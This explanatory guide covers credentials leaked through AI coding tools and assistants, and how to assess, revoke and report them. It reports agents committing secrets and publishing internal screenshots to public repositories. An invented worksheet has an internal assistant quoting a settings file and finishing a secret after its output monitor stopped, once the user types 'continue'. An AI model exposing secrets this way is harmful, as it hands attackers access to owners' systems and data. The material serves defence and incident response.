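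More than a third of the 1,379 secrets give direct access to a database, and 379 of these are database passwords. The rest include 43 logins for public servers and 23 Amazon keys. Most files belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also identified 63 organisations. One file contained the owner password for the database of a medical records app.

Secrets build up as people use the tool. According to Cornelißen, one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, but fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes did, so it makes sense for a company with many projects to check the largest files first. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved the full command in a project file by default. Apiiro reproduced the same behavior with two of Anthropic's newest models, so the cause is the software around the model.

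Apiiro did not test whether any of the credentials worked, but one organisation it notified confirmed that its key was live. Apiiro counted a secret as real if it was either a key in a known provider's format or a password next to a public server address, and an AI reviewer also accepted it (Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 011*). The count therefore leaves out passwords for internal servers and may include some convincing fakes.

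Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that a separate study by GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials of this kind in everything developers had pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files they later deleted. Of these, 5,343, or 17 percent, worked when GitGuardian detected them. The total is about 12 times Apiiro's, which seems to be mostly because Apiiro counted only what was still public in November.

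Scanners did poorly on these files. Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 and TruffleHog flagged 643, while both missed 215. That means they overlapped on only 300 files, so running the two together catches many more than running either alone. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, Apiiro attributes the misses to passwords typed into commands, which have no known format. The scanners' true recall is probably lower, because the count excludes secrets that Apiiro missed.

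Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News that Claude Code had not removed secrets in the past and that the team was looking into ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning. The team acknowledged that scanning might not solve it. Cherny also recommended auto mode, in which classifiers handle routine permission requests. When a reader pointed out that auto mode could save such commands too, he called it a good catch. Users had reported the problem since August 2025. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), those reports closed automatically after 60 days without activity.

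The evidence suggests that Claude Code created the exposed files. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences, and every secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. In 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored a change to the file. Cherny argued that people must have created the files by hand, since Claude Code tells Git to ignore the ones it creates, but the ignore list fails in the situations described above.

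The problem may be shrinking. GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, but the company does not know why.

Cornelißen gives two commands for checking a project. `git ls-files .claude/` shows whether Git tracks the file now, and `git log --all --oneline -- .claude/settings.local.json` shows whether it ever did. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes a rule that rejects attempts to add the file to a repository. The rule does not stop changes to a file that Git already tracks, so a company using it still has to search its existing projects.

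Even if a repository contains no secrets, copies can remain in published packages and images. In April 2026 the security company Lakera found credentials in 33 files across 30 packages on npm. According to Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys*, withdrawing a package version from normal use does not delete the published archive. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, a site for packaged programs, and one Cloudflare access token was in 559 versions of a single image.

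Attackers' programs can find public copies before the owner does. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises an older experiment in which Idan Ben Ari of Cybenari planted fake Amazon keys in public places. Somebody tried the keys left on npm in less than a minute, those on GitHub after about two minutes, and those on an ordinary web server after about two days. A key that spent ten minutes in a public repository has probably reached a stranger, even if the page shows no visitors.

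### Exposed transcripts, screenshots and shared chats

The transcripts in Apiiro's count are one way whole conversations become public. Coding agents often save each session as plain text, including the files they read and the output of commands. When a developer commits the agent's folder along with the code, these transcripts are included, and anyone who reads them can find a key that never appeared in any answer.

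Conversation logs can also leak from the provider. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it, but users could not have discovered the exposure from their own records.

Users who share a link to a conversation publish the text themselves, sometimes more widely than they realise. In the summer of 2025, Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations whose owners had chosen to make the shared link discoverable. OpenAI withdrew the option within days. A developer who shares a debugging session with one colleague may forget that an access token appears 40 messages earlier, so the investigator has to read the entire conversation.

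Text searches miss secrets that appear in images. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes agents that had to prove a fix worked and put their screenshots in public repositories because GitHub's upload function works only in a browser. Researchers at Glow Labs found images from more than 300 organisations. In 93 percent of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, where a company's security team would not normally look. The report concerns billing records and unreleased features, not credentials, but a screenshot of a terminal or settings page can also show a key.

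### Whether the client can take the text back

*The Streaming Rollback Problem*, a blog post on output checks, recommends that the client remove the offending passage when the alarm arrives and show the user that it has done so. It describes this as an improvement but not a fix, because the user may already have read the passage.

How much it helps to delete a leaked credential from the screen depends on the secret and the reader. Few people can memorise 40 random characters in a second or two, so quick deletion gives some protection against an honest user who wasn't looking for a key. It also helps keep the secret from people who see the screen later, such as a colleague who joins a video call or the next person at a shared computer. If the client also deletes the text from the conversation history, the next request won't send it back to the model.

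A user can remember `Tulip-Anchor-47` after one glance. A user who wants the secret can also record the screen or find the data sent by the server in the browser's developer tools. Deleting the text doesn't affect logs or scripts that have already used the key, and a program that calls the API directly need not act on a delete message.

The visible notice has a drawback too, since a dishonest user can learn from it that the string was real. It is usually still worth showing, because an honest user who knows about the leak can report what they copied. Before deleting anything, the software should save a protected record of what it displayed. Otherwise the investigator may not be able to tell whether 20 characters or all 40 reached the screen.

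### A completed exposure worksheet

In this invented incident, a sales employee asks a company's internal assistant why a nightly report failed. The assistant reads a settings file and starts to quote it. The gateway, which is release-first, compares the answer with a list of complete company secrets. The company fills in the worksheet at 14:00 the same day.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which secrets were in the file? | The database password `Tulip-Anchor-47`, and a storage key of 40 random characters from 64 symbols |
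| When did the alarm condition arise? | 10:42:07.0, when the password was complete |
| When did the gateway stop forwarding? | 10:42:07.4 |
| What went out in between? | 32 tokens: 22 of comments and setting names, then 10 with the first 20 characters of the storage key |
| What was left to guess? | Password: nothing. Storage key: 120 bits |
| Did the conversation continue? | Yes. At 10:42:50 the employee typed "continue", and the next answer began with the other 20 characters, which raised no alarm |
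| What is left to guess now? | Nothing for either secret |

| Copy | What it contains | Who can read it | Until when | Check and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's browser | Both secrets, over two answers | The employee, who has no right to database access | First answer deleted after 3 seconds, second open until 11:05 | Employee interviewed, says she copied nothing; local storage empty |
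| Application database | Both answers | 6 support staff | 90 days | Fragment search found 2 records |
| Gateway traces | Both answers, and the whole settings file in each request | 14 engineers and a monitoring company | 30 days | Fragment search found 2 traces; one engineer had opened one of them |
| Model provider | The same as the gateway traces | Authorised provider staff | 30 days under this contract, longer if flagged | Contract checked; provider asked whether it flagged the requests, no reply yet |
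| Saved transcripts | None | Nobody | Not applicable | The assistant saves no files; server folder searched |
| Shared links | None | Nobody | Not applicable | Account's list of shared conversations checked |
| Tool calls and link fetches | None with a secret | Nobody | Not applicable | Tool and proxy logs read for 10:42 to 11:05 |

The company records both secrets as fully exposed and sends them for replacement without waiting for the provider's reply. If it had closed the worksheet at the first stop, it would have listed the storage key as safe from guessing, even though the gateway traces already contained all 40 characters.

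## Revoking and replacing an exposed credential

Revoking a key makes every copy of it useless, including copies nobody has found. Deleting copies can't guarantee this, because nobody can be sure of having found them all. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells users to revoke or replace a leaked secret first, and adds that this may be enough. Erasing the secret from a repository's history takes much more work and can draw attention to it, because anyone with an older copy can compare the two versions and see what was removed.

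Many owners delete the visible copy of an exposed key but leave the key active. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials, which had been public for an average of 12 months. They emailed the organisations responsible, then rechecked the sites and keys.

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
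|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Exposed credentials that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

Within two weeks, half of the exposures disappeared, but only 26 percent of the keys stopped working. Many exposures later came back, probably by accident. A key that reappears on a website does no harm if its owner has revoked it.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports on keys that the company found on public GitHub, confirmed as working in 2022, and later retested. In January 2025 nearly 70 percent still worked, and a year later more than 64 percent did. Some probably belong to abandoned projects, but anyone who finds the others can still use them.

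### The order of work

1. Identify the key and what it gives access to.
2. Decide whether to revoke it at once or issue a replacement first.
3. Revoke it.
4. End any sessions that somebody may have opened with it.
5. Search the usage logs for the whole time it was exposed.
6. Clean up the copies.
7. Tell the people affected.

Responders revoke the key before they search the logs because the search can take hours, and a thief could use the key in the meantime. They clean up the exposed copies later because those copies are evidence. GitHub advises investigators to save logs and affected files before removing anything.

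Whoever handles an exposed credential should look up its permissions in the issuer's records rather than rely on memory. One firmware developer told Demir and colleagues that his exposed GitHub credentials could only read public repositories, but when he checked, they had full access. The 119 working GitHub tokens in that study gave access to 9,720 repositories, and one token alone accounted for 3,496 of them.

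If the issuer allows keys to be disabled, it is better to disable a key before deleting it. AWS points out that the owner can re-enable a disabled key if an application breaks, whereas deletion is permanent.

Step 4 is easy to forget. A thief can use an Amazon key to create temporary credentials, which last between 15 minutes and 36 hours according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Kruse explains in *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key* that replacing the original key doesn't end them, and he suggests a rule that rejects temporary credentials issued before a chosen time. That time must be no earlier than the moment the key stopped working. If the owner disables the key at 14:10 but enters 14:00 in the rule, temporary credentials that a thief created at 14:05 will still work. Similarly, changing a database password usually leaves existing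 connections open until an administrator closes them.

The log search should start from when anyone could first have read the key, which may be long before the alarm. In the worksheet incident, if the assistant had also read the settings file for another employee a week earlier, the search would have to cover that week too. The search should continue past the revocation until the last session has ended. Amazon's activity log typically arrives 5 to 15 minutes late, so an investigator who searches immediately should search again later. By default, the log omits reads of individual stored files, so finding nothing in it does not prove that nobody copied them.

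A thief may also have created other ways in. In an attack investigated by the security company Sysdig, the intruder moved through 19 identities in the victim's Amazon Web Services account, so revoking the first key would not have been enough. An investigator should look for new users, new keys and changed permissions. In GitHub, they should also check for unfamiliar webhooks, which send data to outside addresses, and new deploy keys, which give access to a repository.

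### When a live service depends on the key

Revoking a key stops every program that uses it, so GitGuardian recommends finding out what would break before revoking. GitHub's incident guide, however, calls revocation the most immediate step. Kruse says the owner might disable a key promptly if it can read and change sensitive data, but might create the replacement first if the key can only read data meant to be public.

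Who could have read the key also matters. An outage is usually a smaller risk than leaving a powerful key active after it appears in a public repository. If a key reached one employee and some internal logs, the company can normally take a few hours to replace it without an interruption.

The worksheet incident is of the second kind. If the storage service allows two keys at once, as Amazon does, the company can create a new key, move its programs to it, disable the old key, check that everything works and then delete the old key. The database account probably has only one password, and changing it would break the nightly report and everything else that logs in with it. The administrator can create a second account with the same permissions, move the programs to it and then block the first. If the logs show that somebody is already using either secret, the company should revoke it immediately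 and repair the programs afterwards.

The order changes again when the key belongs to a stranger, as it may when a model has memorised it. The finder cannot issue a replacement or read the usage logs, but anyone with the full value of a GitHub personal access token can revoke it through GitHub's API, without access to the owner's account. The finder has to report most other keys to the issuer.

### How soon somebody tries a leaked key

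Researchers have measured this by planting Amazon keys and waiting for somebody to use them. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a decoy AI server that was open to the internet for five days in May 2026. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports a test by the security company Entro, apparently from 2025. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) covers a test that Clutch Security ran at more sites.

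| Where the key was | Time to first use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `.env` file on a public AI server | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh | CyberDesserts |
| Public GitHub repositories, Pastebin and Reddit | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest | Cabra |
| GitHub and Docker Hub | A few minutes | Help Net Security |
| PyPI, Pastebin and the Postman forum | Several hours | Help Net Security |
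| GitLab, public GitHub gists, Stack Overflow, Reddit and Quora | 1 to 5 days | Help Net Security |
| npm and private GitHub gists | No use seen | Help Net Security |

The CyberDesserts times start when an attacker read the file rather than when the file went online, so they are not comparable with the others. Attackers used only two of the six planted keys. Several attackers read the same key, so the researchers had to infer which reading led to which use. In the clearest case, the same machine read a key and tried it 74 seconds later.

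Results for the same site also vary. Nobody used the key that Clutch posted on npm, but in the older Cybenari experiment somebody tried a key posted there in less than a minute. The first person to try an exposed key isn't always a thief. When a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted keys on GitHub, the first attempts came within minutes, and nearly all of them came from a single company.

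An attacker with a working key can do damage quickly. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes the attack that Sysdig investigated, in which an intruder took keys from public storage that held documents for an AI system. Eight minutes later, the intruder was running code in the victim's account. The intruder also used the victim's access to AI models and started a computer that would have cost $23,600 a month. Taking the source of a leaked key offline doesn't stop others from using the key. Attempts to use one of the CyberDesserts keys continued for at least 17 hours after the server went offline.

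None of these experiments planted a key in a private chat or a company's internal logs. The closest case was the private gist, and nobody used its key. The short times justify revoking publicly exposed keys automatically, but they do not show that a key in an internal assistant's answer will be stolen within minutes. The greater danger there is that a colleague misuses the key, or that somebody breaks into the logs months later.

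### Deciding about doubtful alarms

Often nobody can tell whether a string is a real key, or whether anyone outside the company saw it. A simple rule is to revoke when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that somebody will misuse the key if it stays active, L is the loss that misuse would cause, and C is the cost of replacing the key.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the string is a working key, and a 10 percent chance that somebody would misuse it if so. Then p is 2 percent. If misuse would cost $50,000 and replacement costs $200, the expected loss is

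0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

The expected loss is five times the $200 cost of replacing the key, so the company should revoke it. Leaving the key active would be justified only if the probability of misuse were below 0.4 percent, which is the $200 replacement cost divided by the $50,000 loss.

These amounts are realistic for some keys. Cabra cites an estimate that a thief using stolen access to AI models could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. GitGuardian allows 22 to 45 minutes for assessing a high-risk secret, revoking it and updating the systems that use it. If two engineers each cost $130 an hour, 45 minutes of their time costs $195, not including any outage. If revoking the key immediately would also stop $5,000 in sales, the cost would exceed the expected loss. In that case, the company should issue a replacement before revoking the old key, which avoids most of the outage and still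 ends the exposure.

L should include harm to customers and other outsiders, even if the company would not have to pay for it. A failed login check does not make p zero. GitGuardian estimates that companies that deal only with keys they can confirm as working miss 46 percent of critical secrets, though it uses its own definition of "critical".

Most false alarms leave nothing to revoke, because the flagged string is something like a commit hash or a documentation sample, not a key. Comparing the string with the company's records settles many of these cases in seconds. This weakens the main objection to the policy, which is that responding to the 5,000 or so daily false alarms in the earlier example, at $200 each, would cost $1 million a day.

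Sometimes it is unclear whether a real key was exposed, for example when the monitor masked it on the screen but it may have reached a log. If misuse would cost $50,000 and has a 0.1 percent probability, the expected loss is $50, so a $200 replacement isn't worth it. But if software can replace the key automatically for $2, revoking it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.004 percent. Short-lived keys also make revocation easier to justify, because programs that use them already fetch new ones regularly, so revoking one early causes little disruption.

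Somebody has to build and test the automation, and a mistake in it can shut down many services at once. An attacker who can trigger alarms could also force a company to keep replacing its keys. Software should therefore limit how often it revokes the same key and alert a person each time.

### Leaks on GitHub in 2025

Secrets leak too often for owners to handle every case by hand. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits from 2025, which it says is 34 percent more than in 2024. That implies about 21.4 million in 2024, but the company originally reported 23.8 million, so it seems to have revised the earlier figure. The number of commits grew faster, by 42.7 percent, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

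GitGuardian also looked at commits that name Claude Code as a co-author. Of these, 3.2 percent leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. The gap did not last. The rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits written by people alone. (The yearly average of 3.2 percent is higher than the peak month, which is impossible if both figures measure the same thing, so GitGuardian probably calculated them differently.)

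The comparison does not show that Claude Code caused the difference. From April, its commits averaged about twice as many lines as others, so each had more room for a secret. People who use a coding agent may also be less experienced or work on projects that need more API keys. GitGuardian did not adjust for any of this, and it warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool. Coding agents can add secrets by themselves, as Claude Code's permission files showed, but measuring how often they do would require comparing similar developers on similar tasks. GitGuardian also sells secret detection, so it benefits from reporting large numbers.

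### Revocation by the issuer

Some issuers revoke leaked keys without waiting for the owner. GitHub scans public repositories and public npm packages for keys from companies in its partner programme. GitHub says that when it finds one, it alerts the issuer, which checks the key and decides what to do.

Issuers respond differently to exposed keys. Anthropic automatically deactivates Claude API keys found in this way and emails the owner. The payments company Paddle also revokes its keys automatically, according to its *Automatic detection and disabling of exposed API keys* (2025). AWS attaches a quarantine policy that blocks certain risky actions, then notifies the customer and opens a support case. It leaves the key active so that the customer's systems keep running, and the owner still has to revoke it. Clutch found that the quarantine did not prevent all misuse, and that attackers often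 used keys before the AWS alerts arrived.

These programmes mostly cover public places. If a model writes a key into a private chat, an internal log or a private repository, the issuer will not normally find out. The programmes may also not cover new issuers yet. GitGuardian suggests this is one reason it found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys on GitHub in 2025.

An operator can fill part of this gap by connecting its own monitor to the issuer's revocation interface. GitGuardian's *Claude API Key* describes a tool that looks up a leaked Claude key in the owner's organisation and deactivates it. The tool needs an administrator key, which the operator has to protect especially well. To revoke a GitHub personal access token, a monitor needs only the token itself.

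### When a leak has to be reported

Whether a company has to report a leaked credential usually depends on the data it gives access to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A leaked key to an empty test server doesn't meet that definition, but a stranger using a leaked key to open a customer database almost certainly does.

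Under the GDPR, a company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the regulator only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version applies. A company that processes data for a customer must notify that customer without undue delay.

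Sometimes the credential is itself personal data. California's breach law covers a username or email address together with a password that opens an online account. If a chatbot shows one customer's login to another, the company may have to notify the first customer even if nobody used the login. Companies listed in the US must report a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding it is material. Contracts with customers can set shorter deadlines.

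The deadlines are a reason to involve lawyers on the first day, while engineers are still searching the logs. In 2016 attackers used an Amazon key from code on GitHub to access the data of 57 million Uber users. Uber paid the attackers and hid the breach for about a year, and in 2018 it agreed to pay US states $148 million.

In the worksheet incident, if complete database logs show only the usual programs logging in, the company can reasonably conclude that nobody used the password to reach personal data, and it should record its reasoning. If the logs are missing or cover only part of the exposure, the company cannot rule out access, and its lawyers have to judge the risk from what the database contains and who could have read the password.
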